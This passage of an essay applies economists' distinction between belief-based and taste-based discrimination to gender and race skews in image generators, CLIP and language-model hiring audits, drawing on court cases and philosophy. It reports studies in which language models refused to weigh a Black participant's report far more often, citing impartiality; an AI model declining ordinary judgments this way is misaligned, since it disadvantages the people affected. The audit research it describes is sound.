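A model's output can match the workforce figure even if the model hasn't learned that figure. Suppose an image generator would draw 95% of nurses as women based on its training alone, and its developer then tunes it for variety, which divides the odds of drawing a woman by 2.8. The odds fall from 19:1 to about 6.8:1, so about 87% of the pictures show women, almost exactly the US share. An exaggerated belief and a push in the opposite direction have together produced output that looks like an accurate belief.

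Economists have the same difficulty with employers. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) call it an identification problem, because many mixes of belief and preference lead to the same decisions.

### Four employers who make the same decision

In their model, an employer estimates an applicant's productivity with Phelps's formula, then hires anyone whose estimate reaches a threshold. A belief about a group changes the group average in the formula, while a taste changes the threshold, since an employer who dislikes a group requires a higher estimate from its members.

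Bohren and colleagues work through a case in which the employer thinks group A averages 5 and sets a bar of 6. The test has a reliability of 0.8, so an A applicant needs a score of 6.25. Each employer in this table requires 6.75 from a B applicant, but for different reasons:

| Employer | Believed average for B | Bar for B | Score B needs on one test | Average score B needs on four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
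| Dislikes group B | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 | 6.49 |
| Has a low opinion of B's productivity | 3 | 6.0 | 6.75 | 6.19 |
| Some of both | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 | 6.41 |
| Favours group B but badly underrates it | 2 | 5.8 | 6.75 | 6.04 |

If we plot the believed average against the bar, these four employers lie on one line, along with infinitely many other possible employers. Bohren and colleagues call such a line an isodiscrimination curve, the set of all beliefs and preferences that produce the same discrimination.

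All three employers remain possible even after we learn group B's true average. Suppose it is 4.5. A researcher who assumes that employers have accurate beliefs will pick the third employer and infer a mild dislike. If the employer is actually the second, there is no dislike, and if it is the first, the dislike is stronger than the researcher thinks. The researcher can rule out only an employer with an accurate belief and no dislike. That employer would require a score of about 6.38, so a requirement of 6.75 must involve a mistaken belief, a taste or both.

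More evidence about each applicant helps distinguish belief from taste. With four tests, the group average counts for less and the required score moves towards the bar, so the four employers no longer agree. The one who favours group B now requires a slightly lower score from B applicants than the 6.06 required from A applicants. But the extra evidence has to be of the same kind. If the employer sees a school record as well as a test, they may think the record is more informative for one group and the test for the other, and the identification problem returns.

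Economists rarely checked for mistaken beliefs. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten leading economics journals, published between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination and 49 tried to separate taste from belief, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate. Those seven are the "fewer than 7%" in the abstract of the version published in 2025.

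Some economists still look for patterns that beliefs could not produce. In *Statistical Discrimination and the Distribution of Wages*, Bharadwaj, Deb and Renou (2024) work out which pairs of wage distributions are consistent with a general model of statistical discrimination, and interpret any other pair as evidence of taste. Their test suggests taste-based discrimination against Black men in several broad US occupation groups. If the model allows only accurate beliefs, though, mistaken beliefs could also explain the result.

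### An apparent dislike of Americans

Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment that showed how badly the usual method can go wrong. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 worker profiles and named the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles gave the worker's country, gender and age, along with details such as a favourite film. Employers earned one cent for each question a worker they hired had answered correctly.

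| | Americans compared with Indians | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offered | 2.14 cents less | 1.05 cents more |
| Correct answers | 0.65 more | 3.32 more |
| Correct answers the employers expected | 2.72 fewer | 1.89 more |

Employers wrongly expected Americans to do much worse on the questions (third row), by more than enough to account for the lower offers Americans received. A researcher with only the first two rows would see that Americans did slightly better but received lower offers, and would conclude that employers disliked them. The 0.58 points left after accounting for the employers' expectations suggest, if anything, a slight preference for Americans, about as large as the 0.52-cent gap between tea drinkers and coffee drinkers, which the researchers had included as a placebo.

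For gender, the first two rows suggest a dislike of men worth 2.27 points, because men's lead in pay was much smaller than their lead in correct answers. But employers had underestimated men's lead in correct answers. Accounting for this reduces the apparent dislike to 0.84 points.

The researchers then told the employers the true averages and showed them ten more profiles. The extra pay for Indians fell by half, as we would expect if it came from a mistaken belief. The pay gap between men and women grew by 0.64 cents, although the evidence for that change was weaker. Correcting a belief can therefore increase discrimination when people had underestimated a real difference. The researchers did not ask about beliefs again, so the remaining half of the extra pay for Indians could come from taste, or from a belief that the information did not change.

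### What "taste" could mean in a model

There is a reasonable case for applying the word "taste" to models. Becker judged an employer's taste by behaviour, and Bohren and colleagues define it as holding different groups to different standards. Neither definition mentions feelings. If a model gives a man and a woman the same estimated chance of being a doctor but labels only the man "doctor", it has held them to different standards, whether or not it feels anything.

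The case against telling belief from taste in a model is that an employer's beliefs about applicants are separate from the bar for hiring them, while many models have no such division. CLIP produces one match score for each picture and phrase. If women's faces score 0.02 higher for "nurse", we could call that a belief about women or a bonus for them, and nothing else about the score would settle which it is. In Becker's account, prejudice also reduces the employer's profit. The nearest equivalent for a model is lost accuracy, which an auditor can measure but which does the model no harm.

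Taste is therefore most useful as a name for what remains after an auditor accounts for a model's beliefs and the evidence it had. If there is a preference behind that remainder, it belongs to people and can reach the model in at least three ways.

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth, in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020), showed that an algorithm trained on the results of prejudiced decisions does not always inherit the prejudice. Suppose an employer hires men whose expected performance is above 60, but women only if theirs is above 80. An algorithm trained on how well the recruits perform will favour women, because the women hired perform better, while one trained to predict whom the employer hires will reproduce the prejudice.

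A web caption is more like the hiring decision. If someone writes "nurse" under a photograph of a female doctor, nobody checks her job before the picture enters the training data. The model then learns, correctly, that such pictures often come with that word. The caption writer's dislike has given the model a belief that accurately describes captions but not jobs.

Developers of chat-style models usually have people compare answers, then tune the model towards the preferred ones. This tuning could strengthen or weaken the model's stereotypes. Raters who prefer pictures of a job's majority gender, as the participants in Kay and colleagues' experiment did, would reward stereotypes. But *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models tested on hiring slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. The researchers suspect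 that this comes from training meant to correct bias.

Stories written by language models show a similar change. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models of the time linked jobs with "he" and "she" in ways that matched people's stereotypes more closely than they matched US labour statistics. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that women were the main gender in over 80% of stories for 35 of 106 occupations, while men were for only 5. These models overrepresented women compared with both the workforce and people's stereotypes, so neither source alone explains the result. Feedback from raters could explain it, but so could an accurate belief about the characters in recent fiction.

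Researchers can narrow down the source of a model's skew when its developer publishes the training data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) labels the gender attached to each mention of 15 occupations in about 2.1 million examples used to fine-tune the open language model OLMo 3, to see whether they explain the tuned model's behaviour. This kind of comparison can show which stage of training introduces a skew, but the people who wrote the examples may have had beliefs, tastes or both.

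If a developer tells a model to prefer women, the model applies a lower bar to them. This is the clearest case of taste in Bohren and colleagues' sense, and the easiest to trace to the people responsible.

### Mistakes that resemble dislike

A model can also start to disfavour a group without any prejudiced person being involved. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models read good and bad statements about two groups, then chose between them. In one version, the larger group had 16 good statements and 8 bad ones (67% good), and the smaller group had 9 good and 4 bad (69% good). The models mostly chose the larger group, although the smaller one had a slightly better record. The same bias appeared in seven of eight settings where the larger group had the lower share of good statements. When the groups were equal in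 size, the models usually favoured the one with the better record.

An auditor who saw only the choices might suspect dislike of the smaller group. The models seem to have favored the larger group because they gave too much weight to the number of good examples and too little to the share of each group's examples that were good. If vision-language models make the same error, a group that appears in fewer training pictures could be at a disadvantage even if its members are just as likely as others to hold a given job.

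Invented groups provide another check, because no caption or rater can have taught the model to dislike them. In a hiring simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, language models came to sort candidates from made-up ethnic groups into different kinds of job, and did so more than people did (Sky TG24, *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro*, 2026). The models formed these stereotypes from experience within the simulation.

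### Four tests for a vision-language model

The economists' methods carry over to models, with some changes. Each has a result that would rule something out, but none identifies taste on its own:

| Test | Informative result | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the workforce share | The stated share is right but the output isn't | The stated belief does not explain the skew | Tuning, instructions or a failure to use the figure |
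| Add a uniform or badge | The gap survives near-conclusive evidence | Beliefs about group averages are not enough to explain it | Taste, or a failure to use the evidence |
| Supply the correct figure | The output moves towards it | A mistaken belief may have contributed | Whether the model follows any figure in the prompt |
| Count errors where true jobs are known | The errors differ from those an accurate, even-handed model would make | Accurate beliefs alone are not the cause | Mistaken belief or taste |

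#### Asking for the workforce share

An auditor can ask a model what percentage of US surgeons are women and compare the answer with the pictures it draws. The auditor can then split the total error using the odds from the shift-and-exaggeration regression. Suppose women are 25.9% of surgeons, the model answers 20%, and 5% of its pictures show women. The odds of a woman are 6.6 times too low in the pictures. The model's mistaken belief accounts for a factor of 1.4, so most of the error, a factor of about 4.7, comes from something other than this belief.

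This works only if the same model answers the question and produces the picture. A model like CLIP can't answer the question. In some products, a language model writes the prompt for a separate image generator, so its answer shows nothing about what the generator learned.

Models may also give the answer that their training rewards. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares how people and two language models judged someone who used base rates to guess a person's job from their gender. In all but one condition, the models rated the guesser less favourably than people did. A model that tends to object to such guesses might answer "equally likely" even if its pictures follow a strong association. An auditor could reduce the problem by asking for a percentage in a stated country and year, which is a question of fact. In Fact-or-Fair, GPT-4o was nearly always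 right on factual questions about gender but chose almost evenly between individuals, so a model's knowledge and behaviour can differ.

#### Adding a uniform or a badge

Better evidence should shrink a gap that comes from beliefs, but not necessarily straight away. Take the hospital from the earlier example, with three nurses for every doctor, where women are 88% of nurses and 40% of doctors. This is how an accurate model would judge a woman and a man as the evidence gets stronger:

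| How much more common the evidence is among doctors | Chance that she is a doctor | Chance that he is a doctor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 13.2% | 62.5% | 49 points |
| 4 times | 37.7% | 87.0% | 49 points |
| 20 times | 75.2% | 97.1% | 22 points |
| 200 times | 96.8% | 99.7% | 3 points |

A gap caused by beliefs about how many women are doctors closes only when the evidence of a person's job is nearly conclusive, such as a readable badge that states it. An auditor who found the same gap for bare faces and for people in white coats might therefore conclude too soon that the model had a taste against female doctors. If the model still scored women 20 points lower when the badge was readable, those beliefs could not explain the gap.

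Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with résumés in *JobFair*. They treated a gender gap as taste-based if it stayed the same regardless of how much of a résumé the model was given, and as statistical if it changed. Seven of the ten language models they tested scored men lower in at least one industry, and for eight of the ten the gap did not vary with the length of the résumé. By their definition, the bias was mostly taste-based. However, a longer résumé adds different kinds of evidence instead of more of the same kind, and Bohren and colleagues show that the method fails in that case.

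Vision-language tests have covered parts of this design. *GenderBias-VL* (2024) generates pictures of people at work, makes a version of each with the other gender, and asks models to choose the person's job from two similar ones, one mostly male and one mostly female. This isolates the effect of gender because the other evidence stays the same. FairLens includes decisive evidence in some questions but not in others, but it does not test the same question both ways. The FACET photographs that Yasser and colleagues used contain uniforms and tools, but nobody graded how informative each picture was.

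None of the three adds evidence step by step for the same person and the same question. An auditor could do this with generated pictures, starting with only a face and then adding scrubs, a stethoscope and a badge. To follow the economists' method more strictly, the auditor would show one, then two, then five similar photographs of the same person at work. If a gap remained, it might still be because the model could not read the badge, so the auditor should also check that it reads badges equally well on women and men.

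#### Supplying the correct figure

The auditor can also put the true figure in the prompt, for example that 87.3% of US nurses are women, and see whether the share of women in a new batch of pictures moves towards it. A second batch with a false figure, say 60%, is an essential control. If the output follows both figures equally, the model is complying with the prompt, and the test is weak evidence of what it had learned before.

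If a model's output doesn't change when its prompt includes the correct figure, taste is not the only possible explanation. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, told participants exactly what share of the men and of the women in a pool had passed a performance bar, and they still exaggerated the differences between the groups. The gap between their first assessments of candidates from stronger and weaker groups was 75% larger when those groups were in the same pool than when each was paired with an equally strong group, although the candidates' actual chances were the same. On average across the pools, participants did not discriminate against either gender, so dislike of women or men is a poor explanation. A model could distort a correct figure in its prompt in the same way.

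CLIP takes no instructions, so the equivalent is to train it further on pictures whose captions reflect the correct rate. This is a stronger intervention, since training can change a preference-like bonus as easily as a belief. Success would therefore show that the skew can be fixed, but not whether it came from a belief or a preference.

#### Counting errors where the jobs are known

With job labels, an auditor can calculate how often an accurate model with no preference would mistake a doctor for a nurse, then compare that rate with the actual error rate. For the model that Yasser and colleagues tested, the auditor would need to know how much the uniforms and other clues in the photographs reveal about a person's job.

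Unequal error rates alone do not show that a model uses gender, because a model that ignored gender would still mislabel more of the female doctors if fewer of them were pictured with a stethoscope. GenderBias-VL's matched pairs avoid this problem because both versions of a picture contain the same clues. Even if an auditor ruled out accurate beliefs, the remaining error could come from a false belief about how many doctors are women or from a higher threshold for labelling a woman a doctor.

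### What 35,280 résumés revealed

A large hiring experiment, *Automating inequality?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 16, 2026), comes close to several of these tests, although it used only text. Six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, with a randomly assigned gender in each prompt (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026). Models then scored the résumés and recommended pay. The six included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 (Antipov, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, 2026).

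The models put more stress on friendliness and helping colleagues in résumés for women than in those for men. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time.

The models also scored women and men differently, in a way that depended on who usually does the job:

| Outcome | Result for women |
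|---|---|
| Score, in jobs where women are under 10% of workers | About 2.7% lower |
| Score, in jobs where women are over 80% of workers | Higher by a similar amount |
| Score, averaged over all jobs | Almost no difference |
| Chance of passing the first screening, in jobs where women are under 10% | 4.8 percentage points lower |
| Recommended pay, average | 1.6% lower |

A general dislike of women would have lowered their scores in every job, so these results are strong evidence against it. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School points out in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the models penalised whichever gender was in the minority. That looks like a belief about who does each job, wrongly used to judge who does it well. But a separate taste for each job, learned from people who think that women do not belong on building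 sites or men in nurseries, would produce the same scores.

The evidence on whether more information reduces bias is also mixed. Antipov reports that when the researchers gave the models each candidate's detailed education and experience, the differences in wording shrank but the scoring bias remained. Models also gave the same résumé a different score when the researchers changed only the stated gender. Because every résumé leaves some doubt about how well the person would do the job, a belief about groups can still affect the score. A gap like this would suggest taste only if the résumé contained everything relevant.

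An instruction to favour women had a much clearer effect, raising their scores by more than 20%, while asking for gender neutrality changed little, Carrasco Farré notes. The increase is several times the original gap, and it is a taste in the economists' sense. We know where it came from because the researchers wrote it into the prompt.

The pay recommendations may not involve productivity. On a monthly salary of $5,000, the average recommended gap between men and women was about $79, rising to about $186 in jobs where their actual pay is especially unequal. A model that treated the request as a question about typical pay would recommend less for women because employers do pay them less. Its belief that women earn less could be correct, though the average recommended gap was far smaller than the real one.

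When the researchers used a name to indicate gender instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended less for women in jobs with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 recommended more. The same model can therefore appear to have opposite tastes depending on whether the test states gender or implies it with a name.

The study's design partly explains why the source of the discrimination remains uncertain. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of this research as inspired by correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's group. Such studies work well for showing that discrimination exists. To find its source, the researchers would also have needed to measure the models' beliefs about how productive women and men are in each job.

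### When a model declines to judge

A model can disadvantage a group without rating it poorly or holding it to a higher standard. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on a game with a known correct answer. The model had to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from, using its own draw and a report from another participant. The report was true 80% of the time, but the model was not told this and had to estimate the participant's reliability. An estimate of 0.5 meant giving the report no weight.

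In the most extreme case, a model ignored the report in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the participant as Black, compared with 9% when it described them as white. Yet when the models did make an estimate, they trusted Black participants slightly more. Suppose a model gives 0.80 for a Black participant and 0.78 for a white one when it makes an estimate. With those rates of ignoring the report, the average falls to 0.66 for the Black participant and 0.75 for the white one.

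By Becker's measure, this resembles a taste, because the models give up useful information to avoid relying on someone. But the refusals cited impartiality as the reason, and they mentioned race when the description was "Black" but not when it was the Spanish word "negro". A dislike of a group should not depend on the language of its name. A learned rule about sensitive words explains this pattern better, and such a rule is neither a belief about the group nor a preference against it.

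Telling the models that reports were sometimes wrong roughly doubled how often they ignored one, but it did not change the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records. Arnold and colleagues instead had five model configurations play twelve rounds and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. The gap then fell below 0.02 in four of the five.

Face audits could miss the same kind of gap. A model might answer "Cannot tell" more often for Black people in white coats than for white people in white coats. An auditor who discards those answers and compares only the remaining job labels may then find no difference between the groups.

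## Whether accuracy would make the skew acceptable

Suppose an auditor found a model that applied the same standard to every group and correctly estimated that women are 87.3% of US nurses and 25.9% of surgeons. People could still disagree about which uses of those rates are acceptable. A picture editor might use the nursing figure to illustrate an article on nursing, and a hospital might use it to rank applicants, but only the hospital would be using it against a particular person.

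### A true generalisation about women

US employment law has dealt with a very similar question. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The U.S. Supreme Court case *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978) concerned the undisputed generalisation that women live longer than men on average. Because the average retired woman therefore collects a monthly pension for longer, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, which had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees, made women pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men in comparable jobs.

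The department's averages were correct, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it. Title VII protects individuals, and many of these women would not live as long as the average man. Those women took home less pay throughout their careers and would get nothing extra in retirement. The Court wrote that even a "true generalization about the class" does not justify turning away a person whom it does not fit. The department could not know in advance which women would die earlier, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to charge all women more.

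The department also argued that without the extra charge, men would subsidise women's pensions. The Court replied that group insurance always involves such subsidies. Healthy people help pay for the care of the less healthy, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. Congress had ruled out sorting employees by sex, and Title VII has no defence for an employer who can show that one group costs more.

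Chief Justice Burger, dissenting on this point, thought an employer should be free to apply reliable statistics when it cannot tailor a scheme to the individual, as with a pension. But he accepted that an employer could not turn women away from heavy labour because most women are thought less strong than men, since an individual woman can prove the generalisation wrong in her own case. Justice Blackmun drew a similar contrast between lifespan, which nobody can measure in advance, and qualifications, which an employer can test before hiring.

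Even the dissent would therefore give little support to a hospital that ranked nurses by their faces, because the hospital can check each nurse's licence and work record. The hospital's generalisation is also less relevant than the department's, because longevity directly affects the cost of a pension, while women's share of nursing jobs does not measure how well a particular man would do the work.

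The ruling did not bar using the statistics for other purposes. The Court said an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy the largest pension available for that sum on the open market. Burger pointed out that insurers in that market could still take longevity into account. Title VII governs hiring, pay and working conditions, so the Court's reasoning gives no grounds for objecting to a magazine that illustrates nursing with mostly female nurses.

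### Comparing an employer with the qualified pool

A year earlier, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court had considered how to use group figures as evidence. The federal government accused a school district in suburban St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers, who made up 1.4% of its staff in 1972–73 and 1.8% the next year. The trial court saw nothing suspicious in this because only about 2% of the pupils were Black.

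The Supreme Court said this comparison was fundamentally mistaken and that the right one was with qualified teachers in the area where the district could hire. The general population can be a fair benchmark for a job such as truck driving, which many people can do or easily learn, but it may be of little use when a job requires special qualifications.

It was still undecided which area to count. Black teachers were 15.4% of all teachers in the city and county of St. Louis together, but 5.7% in the county alone. The city's schools had a policy of trying to keep their teaching staff half Black, so the district argued that including the city distorted the comparison.

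The Court showed how much depended on this choice by calculating how far the district's hiring was from what chance would produce. If an employer hires *n* people from a pool in which a group's share is *p*, and *x* of those hired belong to the group, the shortfall in standard deviations is

$$z=\frac{np-x}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

A standard deviation measures how much the number would typically vary by luck. The Court treated a gap of more than two or three as a reason to doubt that an employer had ignored race. In the two years after Title VII began to apply to it, the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 were Black:

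| Benchmark | Black teachers expected | Black teachers hired | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county (15.4%) | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| County only (5.7%) | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

The same hiring record looks like strong evidence of discrimination under one benchmark but is inconclusive under the other. The Court wrote that what such figures prove "obviously depends upon the figures to which they are compared", and it sent the case back to the trial court to settle the benchmark. Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the government had already proved its case. About a third of the district's new teachers had been living in the city, so he saw no reason to exclude the city from the benchmark.

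The Court also distinguished between an employer's existing workforce and its current hiring. Even against the 5.7% benchmark, the number of Black teachers on the whole staff was more than five standard deviations below the expected number. But much of that staff had joined before March 1972, when Title VII began to cover public employers. A workforce figure reflects decisions going back decades, so it can be poor evidence of how an employer behaves now. The Court thought the share of Black people among actual applicants would be "very relevant", but it found no clear evidence of that share in the record.

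### Why a court may use a base rate and an employer may not

A court can, without inconsistency, draw conclusions from group figures while forbidding an employer to do so, because the court is judging the employer on the employer's own record. A district that ignores race will, over hundreds of decisions, tend to hire a mix of people like the qualified pool, so a large gap between the two is evidence about how that district makes decisions.

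An employer who rates a man lower because few nurses are men has learned nothing about him. A court would make the same mistake if it found a school district liable because most other districts in the state discriminate.

The figures also don't show what happened to any one applicant. In Hazelwood, the appeals court separately examined the individual claims of 55 rejected Black applicants. It asked whether each had applied, was qualified and was turned down while the district kept looking for people with similar qualifications, and it found 16 cases of discrimination. The district was entitled to answer the statistics with better ones. A jobseeker whom a model has ranked 400th because of her face will probably never find out, so she can't challenge the ranking.

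Hazelwood supports auditing hiring software against the mix of qualified candidates, the benchmark LinkedIn chose. It doesn't support using equal shares or the national workforce, unless one of these happens to match the qualified pool. It also doesn't supply a benchmark for an image generator, which isn't choosing among applicants.

### Rules that ignore gender and still exclude

A hiring rule can exclude more of one group without mentioning the group. A minimum height requirement, for example, would exclude more women than men. US lawyers call this disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into Title VII, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. If a worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related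 and necessary for the business. According to the National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), the worker can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs without the same harm.

The federal government has been retreating from this doctrine. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give such cases low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department called the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. The commission then asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In December it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). But the law firm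 Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and another firm, Ogletree Deakins, notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under the statute.

The change matters more for a tool that ignores gender but favours, for example, uninterrupted careers than for one that scores applicants by their apparent gender, which is closer to the unequal treatment in Manhart.

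### Can an accurate belief wrong someone?

The law settles what employers may do, but not whether there is anything wrong with the belief itself. In 1995, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. Most of the Black men in the building may well have been staff, so her guess could have followed from an accurate base rate.

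The philosopher Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) and related papers that a belief about a person based on statistics about their group can wrong them even if the evidence supports it and nobody acts on it. She argues that we owe it to people to see them as more than instances of a statistic. Basu also thinks that the moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs, so a base rate that would justify a guess about the weather may not justify one about a stranger's job.

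Critics doubt that believing what the evidence supports can be wrong, and would say the wrong lay in what the woman did. For a hiring tool, this dispute matters little in practice, because ranking someone lower is an act. Basu's argument is harder to apply to CLIP itself, which owes nobody anything, though the people who build the tool and rely on its scores may owe applicants something. The argument applies even less to a generated picture of a nurse, because it shows no real person whose job anyone could misjudge.

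Jessie Munton, also a philosopher, looks for a flaw in the reasoning rather than a wrong to the person being judged. *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) argues that someone can hold a correct generalisation and still be mistaken about its scope. For instance, someone who knows that 87.3% of US nurses are women may also assume that the share is similar everywhere, or that it would stay the same if nursing paid more or recruited differently. They would then be treating a fact about one country and period as a fact about women and men.

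This is a useful criticism of vision-language models, because their associations between faces and job titles aren't tied to a country or year. It applies to illustration as well as ranking. A generator that drew the US mix for every request would misapply an accurate figure whenever the user had another country in mind. But the criticism doesn't apply when the figure is used only for the country and year it describes. A picture captioned "US nurses, 2025" could show 87% women without this flaw.

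### The cost of ignoring base rates

Tamar Szabó Gendler uses the coat-check story for a different purpose in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011). Gendler argues that in a society where race and gender predict people's jobs, everyone's judgment suffers. The associations distort how people who absorb the base rates see individuals, while those who refuse to use the base rates discard information and make some avoidable mistakes.

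Gendler draws on experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues on "forbidden base rates". Participants who set insurance premiums were generally willing to charge more in neighbourhoods with a higher fire risk. Many became unwilling once they learned that these neighbourhoods were mostly Black, although this did not change the risk.

Gendler is right that ignoring a base rate can make judgments less accurate, but how much less depends on what else one knows. According to Franklin, all the club's attendants wore uniforms, and he was not wearing one. Even if nine in ten of the Black men there were staff, the chance that a man without a uniform was an attendant was close to zero. His lack of a uniform was better evidence than the base rate, and the woman did not use it.

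For the same reason, Gendler's dilemma is less severe in hiring than it first appears. An employer can ask for evidence that makes the base rate almost irrelevant. When a face is the only evidence, a model that answers questions can decline to guess. The dilemma does apply to factual reporting, since a model that refused to say that most US nurses are women would withhold a fact without benefiting anyone.

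### The defence from efficiency

A more direct argument from economists is that employers who use accurate base rates make fewer mistakes, and Phelps's formula shows how many fewer. Suppose two groups of equal size have average productivity of 60 and 50, with a variance of 100 within each group. One employer uses the group averages, while another ignores groups, starts from the overall average of 55 and gives the test score the best possible weight.

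| Reliability of the test (γ) | Average squared error, using groups | Average squared error, ignoring groups | Error avoided by using groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 2% |

Using group membership reduces the employer's errors, but improving the test reduces them far more. An employer who ignored groups and switched from the weaker test to the stronger one would cut the average error by about four-fifths. Employers who can easily guess from group membership may also have less incentive to look for a better test.

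Moreover, the calculation counts only the employer's errors and leaves out the harm to individuals whom the average misjudges. If workers respond to low expectations by training less, the employer's belief can also help create the difference it predicts. Efficiency is a reasonable defence when the stakes are low, the group difference is large and better evidence is expensive. Hiring usually fails the first two conditions and only sometimes meets the third, and workforce shares do not measure productivity in any case.

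The efficiency argument barely applies to illustration. Someone who asks for ten pictures of surgeons is not trying to predict anything about a particular surgeon, so there are no prediction errors about individuals for a base rate to reduce.

### Spriggs's criticism of the concept

Some economists object to how their discipline talks about statistical discrimination. In June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, William Spriggs published an open letter called *Is Now a Teachable Moment for Economists?* Spriggs taught at Howard University and was chief economist of the AFL-CIO, the US federation of trade unions. He argued that economists too often treat race as a natural fact about people instead of something that laws and institutions have made, and then look for a deficiency in Black workers to explain unequal outcomes. On this view, the concept of statistical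 discrimination makes matters worse by presenting an employer's low opinion of Black workers as a rational response to the facts.

The usual answer is that economists explain discrimination without excusing it. Phelps wrote in 1972 that discrimination harms its victims no less when it is statistical, and Aigner and Cain found unequal pay for equally productive people disturbing even when the group averages were accurate. The theory also doesn't require one group to be less able. In Coate and Loury's model, the two groups start out identical, and employers' expectations create the gap.

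That defends the theory well, but it is a weaker defence of how researchers have used it. Bohren and colleagues' review found that economists have rarely tested whether the beliefs were accurate. Calling a belief "statistical" can make it sound measured when nobody has measured it. Anyone who calls a model's skew "just statistics" invites the same criticism unless they can name the population and show that the rate is right.

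Even a correct rate leaves part of Spriggs's complaint unanswered, because it says nothing about how the groups came to differ.

### When the workforce already reflects discrimination

J. Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas address that problem in *Systemic Discrimination* (2022). They start from total discrimination, the gap in how people with the same underlying qualifications fare. Part of it may be direct, meaning that a decision-maker treats two people differently who differ only in their group. The rest is systemic and arises because equally qualified people reach the decision with different records, often because of someone else's earlier decision.

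Suppose 100 men and 100 women with the same ability apply to train as surgeons. The head of the training programme prefers men and accepts 60 of them but only 30 women. A hospital then considers everyone who has completed the training, pays no attention to gender and hires half:

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally able applicants | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Accepted for training | 60 | 30 | 33% |
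| Hired by the hospital | 30 | 15 | 33% |

The hospital hires 50% of the trained men and 50% of the trained women, so it does not discriminate directly. Yet an able man had a 30% chance of becoming a surgeon there, compared with 15% for an equally able woman. From the hospital's point of view, that whole gap is systemic. The hospital would also pass the Hazelwood comparison, because women are a third of the qualified pool and a third of those hired. To challenge the result, a woman would have to show that the training programme discriminated, or that requiring this particular training had an unjustified disparate impact.

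A model that learned from this hospital would correctly reflect that a third of its surgeons are women. If it drew 30 of the surgeons and 10 were women, the picture would be accurate and might even help someone notice that something had gone wrong earlier.

Ranking applicants to match the same figure would do harm. Suppose the training programme reforms and sends 40 men and 40 equally good women to the hospital, which has 30 posts. If the hospital hires without regard to gender, it will take about 15 of each. If its software keeps to the old workforce shares, it will hire 20 men and 10 women, so a man's chance of being hired will be 50% and a woman's 25%. The programme's past prejudice would then lead the software to discriminate directly against women, and the next workforce figures would again show one-third women.

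The example assumes we know that the applicants are equally able, which we usually don't know with real workforce data. Part of a gap may come from earlier discrimination and part from differences in what people want to do, which may also depend on what they have seen and been told. Measuring systemic discrimination requires a measure of qualification that earlier discrimination has not affected, and such measures are rare. We therefore can't tell from the 87.3% figure for nurses how much of the imbalance, if any, is unjust.

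### What skewed pictures do to viewers

Illustration has seemed fairly harmless so far, because a picture of an imaginary surgeon doesn't deny anyone a job. It would be more harmful if pictures changed how viewers judged real people.

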